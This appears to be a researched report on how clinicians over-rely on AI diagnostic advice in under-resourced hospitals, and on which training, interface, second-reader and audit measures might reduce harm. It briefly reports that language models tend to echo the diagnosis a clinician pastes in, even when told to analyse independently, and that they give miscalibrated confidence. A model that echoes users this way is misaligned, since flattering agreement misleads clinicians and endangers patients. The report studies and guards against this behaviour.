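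A newly qualified clinical officer who starts work with an AI image reader lacks the decades of practice that the 19 Polish doctors had before the AI arrived. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", which is failing to acquire a skill that training should have produced. They also describe "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns something wrong and mistakes it for competence. An officer who always sees the AI's score first might come to believe that a faint haze beside the heart is harmless because the software never flags it.

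Never-skilling is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare with. In a study like the Polish one, a new officer would do equally badly before and after an outage, and researchers might conclude that nothing had been lost. They would need to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it. Tsim and colleagues make testable predictions, but their paper is theoretical. They cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who received no explanations, but it tested a single encounter with AI, not years of training.

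The little evidence on training itself is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six people are far too few to settle the matter, and a Polish trainee normally has an experienced doctor in the room to explain what the AI missed.

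The risk of never-skilling also depends on what a new officer would learn without AI. Where no radiologist is available to teach, an officer may never become good at reading children's chest X-rays anyway, and software that marks the suspicious area could provide some of the missing instruction. The risk seems greater for skills that officers now learn on the job, such as taking a history or judging how hard a child is working to breathe, if the software makes those skills seem less necessary.

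## Which training and interface measures reduce over-reliance?

The physicians in Pakistan who did worse when ChatGPT's output contained planted errors had all taken a 20-hour AI course, so training does not reliably prevent over-reliance. Researchers have since tested several changes to what clinicians see on screen and when. Some of these help, but they can also slow clinicians down or make them reject good advice.

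A clinician who sees five or six patients an hour has only 10 to 12 minutes for each, so the time an LLM adds or saves matters. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of how long clinicians took with an LLM. Using one added an average of 0.4 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.2 minutes saved to 5.0 minutes added, which is too wide to help much in planning a clinic.

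### Training

The Pakistani trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) required every doctor to finish the course before taking part, so the course's effect remains unknown. The course could have increased the harm by making doctors more comfortable with LLMs. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning doctors to take the course or not, then giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need to include right advice because a course could reduce over-reliance simply by teaching doctors to doubt everything.

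Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. This study also had no group without the lecture.

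Hayden and colleagues recommend combining lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. This seems sensible because students can learn from the discussion which of their changes were mistakes, feedback that a clinical officer working alone rarely gets.

Training adds no time to consultations, but an officer could see 100 to 120 patients in the 20 hours it takes, and a hospital with one officer on duty may have nobody to cover. Training doesn't seem to stop doctors from using good AI advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, trained physicians scored far higher with GPT-4o than without it.

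### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore group's follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, changed the interface instead of the training. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

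The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, a reminder that it is sometimes wrong. The second was a confidence score for the particular recommendation, shown as a percentage and a colored light. The score was the average of confidence ratings from three LLMs made by different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1).

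Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped because they always appeared together.

A hospital would need to know how the overall difference of 7.6 points divides between the flawed and the sound recommendations. If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, the physicians did about 15 points better on those. But the nudge might also have made them doubt good advice. For example, a hypothetical gain of 18.2 points on the flawed cases and loss of 3 points on the sound ones would give the same average. With that split, the nudge would lower the average score by about 0.9 points if only one recommendation in ten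 were wrong, as in an ordinary clinic with a fairly good LLM. A measure that works when half the advice is wrong may therefore not work when most of it is right.

A number and a color take only a few seconds to read. A red light should take longer, because the physician is supposed to stop and reconsider. The trial allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, close to the 12 minutes an officer has per patient when seeing five an hour.

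### When all three models share an error

According to the registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light is red if the average confidence is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if the average is 100%, and orange in between. The table applies this rule to a wrong recommendation, using invented ratings and a benchmark accuracy of 90%.

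| How the three models judge the wrong advice | Ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three see the error | 30, 40, 50 | 40% | Red |
| One sees the error | 40, 100, 100 | 80% | Red |
| One has slight doubts | 85, 100, 100 | 95% | Orange |
| All three share the error | 100, 100, 100 | 100% | Green |

The rule is strict, since clear disagreement from one model can turn the light red, and slight disagreement can prevent a green. But it fails in the last row because the average can't distinguish three models that agree on correct advice from three that have made the same mistake. When they share a mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which is probably worse than seeing the wrong answer alone. The trial kept standard safety warnings on the screen even when the light was green, though people may soon stop reading a warning that never changes.

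Earlier comparisons showed that models from different companies share many errors, and one of the three raters here, GPT-5.1, also generated the advice. In the trial, the researchers introduced the errors by altering recommendations, so GPT-5.1 could have flagged advice it would not have generated. It is more likely to approve its own mistakes, so the light may work less well on an LLM's natural errors than on planted ones.

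The three models also receive the same notes, so if the clinical officer types "chest X-ray normal" for the feverish three-year-old, the light could well be green. Counting her breaths and entering the number might help, but adding a fourth model would not.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A commit-first design makes clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so they have to form an opinion and any disagreement is visible. A clinician who has written "fast breathing, probable pneumonia" would at least have to cross that out before deferring to a low pneumonia score from an AI image reader.

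Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters when physicians consult the AI, using 70 US physicians and a customized GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other wrote its answers first, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and received a comparison of its views with the AI's. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the answer-first group 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians using conventional resources averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the answer-first group (p = 0.026). *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found comparable accuracy whether specialists used the AI throughout or only after making a first diagnosis.

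Committing first could still help physicians resist bad advice, despite these results. The AI in Everett's trial scored 87% on its own, so physicians had much more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The commit-first group was also at a disadvantage because the AI tended to echo the answers that physicians pasted in, despite instructions to analyze the case independently first. A better design would send the AI the facts of the case and withhold the clinician's diagnosis until it had replied.

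Other experiments suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's provides limited protection. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered questions before seeing an LLM's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw them. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer 17 times (35%), about the same share as in several of the earlier experiments. Goddard's GPs and the health workers in Kano had also written down their own plans first, and they were still poor at telling good advice from bad.

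Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's could also make people cling to a wrong one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes experiments in which each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%, which helps only if confident people are usually right.

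Clinicians who commit to an answer first still accept some of the AI's advice. Chanda's physicians accepted 64% of the corrections they needed. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. On specialist cases, their plans followed 30.2% of recommended practice before the review and 60.4% after it, and very few of their changes were harmful.

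In Everett's trial, committing first added 57 seconds per case, though this difference could be due to chance. The increase was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. At five or six patients an hour, this would add five to nine minutes each hour, which at the upper end is most of one consultation. Those physicians wrote out several diagnoses with evidence for and against each. Typing a single working diagnosis should take much less time, and Penda's officers already type one before AI Consult comments on it.

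### Explanations and citations

An explanation should help clinicians reject wrong advice if it exposes bad reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images highlighting what had influenced the AI.

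Clinicians who saw a standard AI with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline. With a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanation images openly showed the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An officer with little training in radiology would probably find such a mistake even harder to recognize.

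Written explanations from an LLM have done better overall, but not by making clinicians more skeptical. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a brief answer. Part of this advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). In cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

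Seeing the reasoning made little difference to how often the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses, but they accepted right ones more often, in 91% to 94% of cases compared with 81% to 90% without it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a stronger version of this pattern. When physicians could see how an AI had used tools to reach its answer, they distrusted 4.6% of its correct outputs, compared with 52.9% for a version without tools. They trusted 23.9% of its incorrect outputs, compared with 27.4% for the version without tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations therefore seem more useful for reducing under-reliance than over-reliance.

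Citations can make over-reliance worse. In Chanda's study, physicians judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer. When the physician was initially right and the LLM was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. They also accepted correct advice more often when a source seemed to support it (77% compared with 34%). The researchers did not randomly assign the support, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

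Step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the brief answer. At 240 words a minute, reading the extra 126 words takes about half a minute, or around three minutes an hour for a busy officer. Checking the citations would take longer, especially over a slow connection.

### Several options instead of one recommendation

Some designers hope clinicians will think harder if the AI doesn't tell them what to do. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. The cases were difficult, and the AI's advice on them was often poor.

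Physicians chose the best treatment in 47.1% of decisions without AI, 56.3% when the AI gave a single recommendation, 47.9% when it gave options to consider and 42.9% when it gave options to avoid. The single recommendation was significantly better than the options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from working without AI.

Always following the single recommendation would have produced the best treatment only 31.8% of the time, so the physicians must have improved on it. When the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. When shown a list of options to consider, they tended to pick from it whether or not the advice was good, as the radiologists had with a list of possible diagnoses. Showing options to avoid led some physicians away from good treatments.

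The median decision took 106 seconds, which would fit into a short consultation, but these specialists were given the facts already written out. An officer without their training may be less able to improve on a poor recommendation.

### Confidence scores

An AI can also display a confidence score with each answer, but the score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten answers with a 90% score are right. Even then, experiments on how people respond have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying confidence levels helped participants follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither participants' confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

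Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that LLMs gave the same confidence scores for patients from contexts they had never been trained on as for textbook cases. A score calibrated in London may therefore mean very little in a district hospital in Kenya. Reading the score takes seconds, but a low score on a correct answer can lead the officer to reject that answer.

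### Saying nothing when the AI is unsure

Software can withhold low-confidence answers instead of showing them with a low score. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes that a medical AI offer a suggestion only when its confidence passes a threshold, so that clinicians have fewer suggestions to check and can trust each one more. This assumes that clinicians do as well when the AI withholds a suggestion as they would have done without the AI.

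Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that this assumption doesn't fully hold. They gave 259 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the software replaced its wrong predictions with a message that it was deferring to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

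| Treatment decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Having the AI abstain prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence about pneumonia to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that silence was not an opinion. A missed treatment is more dangerous for the three-year-old girl than an unnecessary one.

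Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than doctors, lost 18 points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions, compared with 10 points for physicians. When the AI abstained instead, they regained 13 of those points, while physicians regained only two. Clinical officers also train for less time than doctors, so they might benefit more from abstention, but these subgroup results are exploratory. Clinicians who had used decision support before regained all their lost accuracy when the AI abstained. They were also more likely to be physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

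The software in this trial withheld every wrong prediction because the researchers already knew the diagnoses, an advantage no real system has. In the earlier invented example, an AI is wrong about 10 of 100 children and the clinician makes 20 errors with its help. Suppose the AI abstains on 20 children, including seven of the 10 it would get wrong. If the clinician does as well on those 20 as without AI, total errors fall only to 19.5, because the AI has also withheld 13 right answers. If the clinician's error rate on those 20 is instead seven percentage points higher than without AI, matching the fall in accuracy in Jabbour's trial (which was not statistically significant), the total is about 21, slightly more than the 20 errors made when the AI shows every prediction.

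When the AI abstains, clinicians don't have to spend time checking a suggestion, but they have to work out the case unaided. Participants also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained. A message such as "not assessed, check for pneumonia" might reduce the missed treatments, but it would need to be tested separately.

### Fewer alerts, or graded ones

Fewer false alarms should make clinicians take each alert more seriously, and grading alerts by severity lets them respond to the most dangerous problems first. But clinicians can ignore even accurate alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which software analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognized more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but its alerts did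 not significantly increase the number the dispatchers recognized. Hildt suggests that false alarms, poor training and the lack of any explanation for the alerts may have contributed.

AI Consult rates its alerts red, yellow or green, but officers still often left good red alerts unresolved until Penda began coaching them. The Kenyan studies compared visible alerts with hidden ones, so they can't show how much the colors themselves helped. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give LLMs, warns that prompts meant to make people think can cause alert fatigue and sometimes worsen automation bias.

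Fewer alerts might lead clinicians to reject less good advice, but would also leave more real problems unflagged, making omission errors like those in the Australian prescribing experiment more likely.

The time alerts take depends on how often they interrupt. After Penda's coaching, about 35% of visits had a red alert at the first check, or roughly two an hour for an officer seeing five or six patients an hour. If reading or dismissing each alert takes half a minute, that adds up to a minute an hour, plus the time to do what it recommends. For the feverish girl, the most useful alert would be a reminder to measure her breathing rate, because counting it takes one minute and gives the officer evidence that neither the image reader nor the LLM had.

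## What can replace a second reader in a hospital that has none?

A hospital without a second reader can still check AI-assisted diagnoses, but every substitute misses some kinds of error. A rapid malaria test can't detect pneumonia, and a follow-up call two days later may come too late. Combining several cheap checks helps, provided they don't all fail on the same patients.

| Substitute | Errors it can catch | How soon | What it shares with the first decision | Main cost |
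|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides first, AI reads second | Signs the clinician overlooked on the film or in the notes | Within a minute | The film, the notes, and patients who are hard for both | Software and a little time per patient |
| Remote specialist reviews selected cases | Wrong readings among the cases sent | Minutes to days | The film and the notes | Specialist time and a connection |
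| Cheap confirmatory test | Errors about the one condition it tests for | Minutes to hours | Very little, unless the AI decides who gets it | Test kits and staff time |
| Scheduled follow-up | Illness that persists or gets worse | A day to two weeks | Almost nothing | Staff time and phone credit |
| Referral rules the AI cannot override | Dangerous illness with visible signs | At once | The clinician's examination | Transport, beds and some needless referrals |

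### The clinician decides first and the AI reads second

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested this order with 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and a small one is easy to miss. Each doctor judged 20 chest X-rays, then saw them again with an AI's marks and decided whether to order a CT scan. On the X-rays with a small pneumothorax, doctors at first answered "no" 339 times. They then ordered a scan in 211 of those cases (62%), but did nothing more in the other 38%, despite the AI's correct warning.

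The study used only films that the AI had read correctly, so it can't show how a wrong mark would affect clinicians' decisions. The survey questions were also confusing, and 30% of the answers contradicted each other. Excluding those answers reduces the rise in CT scans ordered for small pneumothoraces from 35 percentage points to 19. A district hospital would also need a follow-up test other than CT.

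In two experiments with written cases, an AI's second opinion sometimes helped doctors and sometimes misled them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, five junior hormone specialists reconsidered difficult cases after reading an AI's answer. When they had been wrong and the AI had suggested something else, they corrected themselves 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes adopted the AI's mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's second opinion improved physicians' final diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

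Because models tend to echo a clinician's diagnosis, the software should withhold that diagnosis until the model has replied. This isn't always possible, because clinicians write their suspicions into their notes. Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies in simulations. The first was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure, which recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes. The second was to run each case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also multiplies the cost of the software by 20, so a hospital might reserve it for the sickest patients.

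The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do when the clinician and the AI disagree. For dangerous conditions, a simple rule is to act on whichever reading is more worrying. Suppose 20 of 100 children with a cough have pneumonia. The doctor recognizes 70% of the pneumonias and the AI 80%, each wrongly suspects it in 10% of the other children, and their errors are independent. The doctor alone would find 14 of the 20. Acting on either reading would find about 19, but about seven more children would get unnecessary antibiotics. This trade is reasonable for pneumonia, where a missed case can kill, but would be much worse for tuberculosis, where treatment lasts for months.

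### What the Swedish mammography trial tested

The strongest evidence for AI as a second reader comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. All the radiologists could see the AI's marks on the image. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations needed only one radiologist.

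*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in a trial of mammography screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do with AI. Screening can find more cancers and still miss some, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

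The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly passed. The result makes a large rise in missed cancers unlikely but doesn't prove a fall. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

A hospital with one reader can't assume it would get the same benefit. In MASAI, software replaced one of two radiologists, while a district hospital would give the software to a single clinician who isn't a radiologist. A second radiologist still read the MASAI examinations with the highest scores, and the district hospital has no one to do that. The women in MASAI were also attending routine screening, where a suspicious image led to more tests before treatment. A doctor seeing a feverish child at two in the morning has to decide on treatment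 using only what the hospital has on site.

Korea's screening program is a closer match because only one reader interprets each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes AI-STREAM, a prospective study in that program. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing how many had to return for tests. That is encouraging for hospitals with one radiologist, but it doesn't show how well a general doctor with AI support would read a child's chest film.

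Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI more independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that any examination with a high enough AI score went to a conference of readers even if neither radiologist had marked it. But a conference can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them, according to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images.

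More screening evidence is coming from a trial that England launched in November 2026, which is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Sending selected cases to a distant specialist

A remote specialist could take the place of the screening conference but probably can't read every film, so the obvious ones to send are those on which the clinician and the AI disagree. In the earlier example, they would disagree about 34 of 100 children if their errors were independent and the only question was whether each child had pneumonia. A hospital that sees 300 such children a month would send about 100 films, which would take the specialist eight or nine hours at five minutes each.

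The hospital should also send out cases in which the clinician and the AI agree, to catch some of the errors they share, starting with children who look sicker than the diagnosis explains.

The specialist should receive the film and the child's age, breathing rate and oxygen level, and should answer before seeing the AI's score or the doctor's diagnosis. Otherwise the same wrong score could mislead both doctors. The specialist still can't notice anything that is missing from both the film and the message.

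A remote reviewer's reply can change the treatment if it arrives within half an hour, and it can still help the next morning if the hospital can find the family. After ten days, the longest wait for an X-ray report in the South African figures, the reply is useful only as an audit. The Kenyan and Nigerian studies did not test remote review of AI-assisted decisions, so its benefit is a guess.

### Tests, follow-up and referral rules

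A confirmatory test can catch a missed diagnosis only if something other than the AI decides who is tested. The Manila tuberculosis program, for example, also tested anyone with symptoms.

For the feverish three-year-old, the cheapest useful checks are a one-minute count of her breaths and a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that estimates the oxygen in her blood. Under WHO's guidance, 40 breaths a minute or more is fast at her age. Neither measurement proves that she has pneumonia, but the image reader can't affect them. A rapid malaria test is also worth doing, though a positive result doesn't rule out pneumonia, because a child can have both.

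Follow-up is the most independent check, because a child who is getting worse will keep getting worse whatever score the software gave, but it comes late. Researchers in the Kenyan trial phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, but a hospital worried about missed pneumonia would have to call the next day. Many families will be hard to reach. In the earlier Penda study, about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. If a hospital reached 40% of families, and the calls identified 80% of the children in those families who were getting worse, it would find only about a third of all the children who were getting worse. So staff also need to tell every family, before they leave, which signs mean they should come back at once.

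The calls also let the doctor learn about some of the image reader's misses, if the nurse records each outcome beside the AI's original score.

Referral rules let staff act on danger signs without a diagnosis. A child who can't drink, has had convulsions, is unusually drowsy or has low oxygen is admitted or sent to a larger hospital. The software may add a reason to refer a patient, but a low AI score may not override a danger sign. In *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026) argue that the thresholds for seeking more help must be explicit and tested, and that AI should guide clinicians through danger signs. These are proposals, not trial results. Referral rules are meant for patients like the infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen who died after a visit to Penda.

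The rule fails if nobody measures the child's oxygen or asks whether the child is drinking. Its list of reasons for referral also has to stay short. Referral can mean a long and expensive journey, and if half of all patients meet the criteria, staff will soon ignore the list as they ignore excessive alerts.

### Re-reading a sample

Another approach is to accept that some errors will get through and measure how many. Tuberculosis laboratories have long done this with sputum smears, which a technician examines under a microscope for bacteria. Uganda's program is one of the best documented. Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program*, describe how it works:

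1. A district supervisor picks ten slides per laboratory each quarter, using the register so that nobody can choose the best ones.
2. A second technician re-reads them without seeing the original results.
3. If the two readings differ, a third reader at the national laboratory decides.
4. The laboratory learns which errors it made.

Nsawotebba and colleagues followed 660 laboratories that took part in slide rechecking from 2008 to 2017. The share of "negative" slides that were really positive fell from 2.9% to 0.7%, and the share of "positive" slides that were really negative fell from 12.8% to 8.6%. The study had no comparison group, so better training or equipment may explain part of the improvement. Rechecking does find errors, though. *Tuberculosis Laboratory Diagnosis Quality Assurance among Public Health Facilities* reports that it found at least one major error in 47 of 201 Ethiopian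 laboratories.

An audit that finds few errors may be missing some. *District level external quality assurance (EQA) of malaria microscopy in Pakistan* (Khan, Walley and colleagues, 2011) describes a program in four districts where supervisors travelled to laboratories, mostly by motorbike, and re-read 24 slides per laboratory each quarter. A round trip took one to four hours, and the reading took about an hour and a half. Supervisors disagreed with the original result on only 0.5% to 1% of slides, compared with 16.7% in a Nigerian study. Khan and colleagues say the technicians may have been unusually good, or the rechecking may have worked poorly.

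A third possibility is that the laboratories missed a large share of infections but disagreement stayed low, as it can when a disease is rare. Only 2.6% of the slides were positive, although the planners had assumed 10%. If the laboratories had missed one infection in five, the missed infections would have made up only about 0.65% of all slides, which is within the range the supervisors found. A random sample of 24 slides from such a laboratory would have had about a one in seven chance of including any missed infections.

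The same arithmetic applies to AI-assisted diagnoses. If a share p of decisions is wrong and the reviewer recognizes every error, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving for n gives:

n = log(1 − desired chance of finding an error) / log(1 − p)

| True error rate | Cases to re-read each month for an 80% chance of finding an error | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
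| 20% | 8 | 14 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a hospital has to re-read a number of cases equal to about three divided by the error rate. If the error rate is 5%, that means 59 cases if reviewers recognize every error, or 85 if they recognize only 70%.

These samples suit a hospital that will investigate every error it finds. Tajikistan's tuberculosis program is similarly strict and accepts no errors in a laboratory's sample, according to *External Quality Assessment of Sputum Smear Microscopy in Tuberculosis Laboratories*. Showing that errors have become more common takes far more cases. The hospital needs about 150 cases, or five months at 30 cases a month, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%.

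A hospital can find errors faster by looking where they are likely. Suppose 300 children with a cough come in a month and the hospital sends home six who have pneumonia. Those six are only 2% of all cases, so a random sample would have to be large to be likely to include one. But if all six are among 60 children who went home despite fast breathing, re-reading 29 of those 60 cases would almost certainly find at least one. This targeted sample would not estimate the error rate for all patients, so a hospital might want a random sample as well.

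The hospital must also keep the evidence needed to recheck diagnoses. *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors* reports that 19 of 33 laboratories in Addis Ababa had kept no slides, so nobody could recheck their work. To allow rechecking of diagnoses made with an AI, the hospital would need to save the film, the AI's score, the software version, the doctor's first diagnosis and what happened to the patient.

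An audit at the end of the month protects later patients, but the girl will have recovered or died by the time someone re-reads her film.

### Before launch, and when something goes wrong

In a silent trial, the software runs on real patients' films but staff don't see its output. The hospital can then compare the AI's answers with those of a specialist who reads the same films. A month of 300 films might include 60 children with pneumonia. If the AI found 48 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the true figure could be from about 67% to nearly 90%. A sample of this size is enough to reject a very poor tool but too small to choose between two fairly good ones.

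Clinicians never see the AI's advice in a silent trial, so the trial can't measure how they respond to it. A correct warning can also go unread, as happened when Penda's hidden alerts recommended a closer examination of a young adult who later died. Someone outside the treating team could read the most serious warnings every day and call the doctor if one seems right.

A software update can change the scores an AI gives. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI on the same examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. This was an improvement, but a hospital that had set its threshold with the older version would have needed to check that threshold again. A cheap precaution is to keep 20 films with known diagnoses and run them through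 the software every month and after every update. If the scores for these films change, the software or its settings have changed.

Planted cases can test the staff in the same way. Tuberculosis programs already send laboratories slides with known answers, which they call panel testing. A hospital could add old films with deliberately wrong AI scores to a practice list, kept separate from real patients' records. A doctor who catches five of ten wrong scores might catch anywhere from about 20% to 80% of such errors in the long run, so the result is a poor measure of skill. The exercise is more useful for teaching, since it shows the doctor what the AI's mistakes look like.

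Incident reports can reveal serious or unusual failures, but they don't measure how often errors occur. Penda's staff filed only 12, while physicians who read a sample of the notes found diagnostic errors in about 30% of visits.

Brey, Gitau and colleagues call for staff whose job includes watching for errors and for drift in a model's output. In a small hospital this may be one named person, who needs the authority to switch the tool off without waiting for the supplier or the ministry. Writing down the triggers for doing so beforehand helps, such as two missed pneumonias in one month's sample or a changed score on the test films. Switching off a tool that prevents more errors than it causes would lead to more errors overall, so the person should be able to turn off only the part that failed, such as the scores for children under five.

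The staff then need a fallback, which outages will force them to use anyway. A paper register, a card of danger signs and a weight-based drug-dosing chart are enough to start with, and a laptop or phone with offline guidelines can supplement them. Staff should rehearse with these on a quiet afternoon, using old cases. Turning the AI off for a whole night of real patients would be more realistic, but it could bring back the errors that the AI normally prevents.

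### A plan for one doctor at night

Suppose a district hospital has one doctor on duty from eight in the evening until eight in the morning. Ten children with a cough have a chest X-ray each night, or 300 a month, and 200 of those 300 go home. The table lists the measures roughly from least to most staff time, counting each hour of a specialist's time as two hours. The times are estimates for this invented hospital.

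| Measure | Time per month | Proven or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| A named person can switch off the tool, with written triggers | 1 hour | Proposal |
| Staff run 20 known films through the software and rehearse on paper | 2 hours | Panel testing is established in laboratories; its use with AI is a proposal |
| The doctor writes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the more worrying reading stands | 2.5 hours | AI as second reader is proven in breast screening; for this use there is support only from simulated cases |
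| A specialist re-reads 59 random cases | 3 specialist hours | Errors fell in Ugandan laboratories, without a comparison group; for AI it is a proposal |
| Breathing count, oxygen level and danger-sign card for every child, and a malaria test for fever | 10 hours, plus test kits | The tests are proven; the rule that AI can't override them is a proposal |
| A nurse phones the 200 families the next day | 17 hours | Proposal |
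| A remote specialist reads about 100 disagreements | 8 to 9 specialist hours | Proposal |
| Silent trial of 300 films | 15 specialist hours, once | Proposal |
| A second clinician works every night | 360 hours | Common in larger hospitals; as a check on AI, supported only by simulations |

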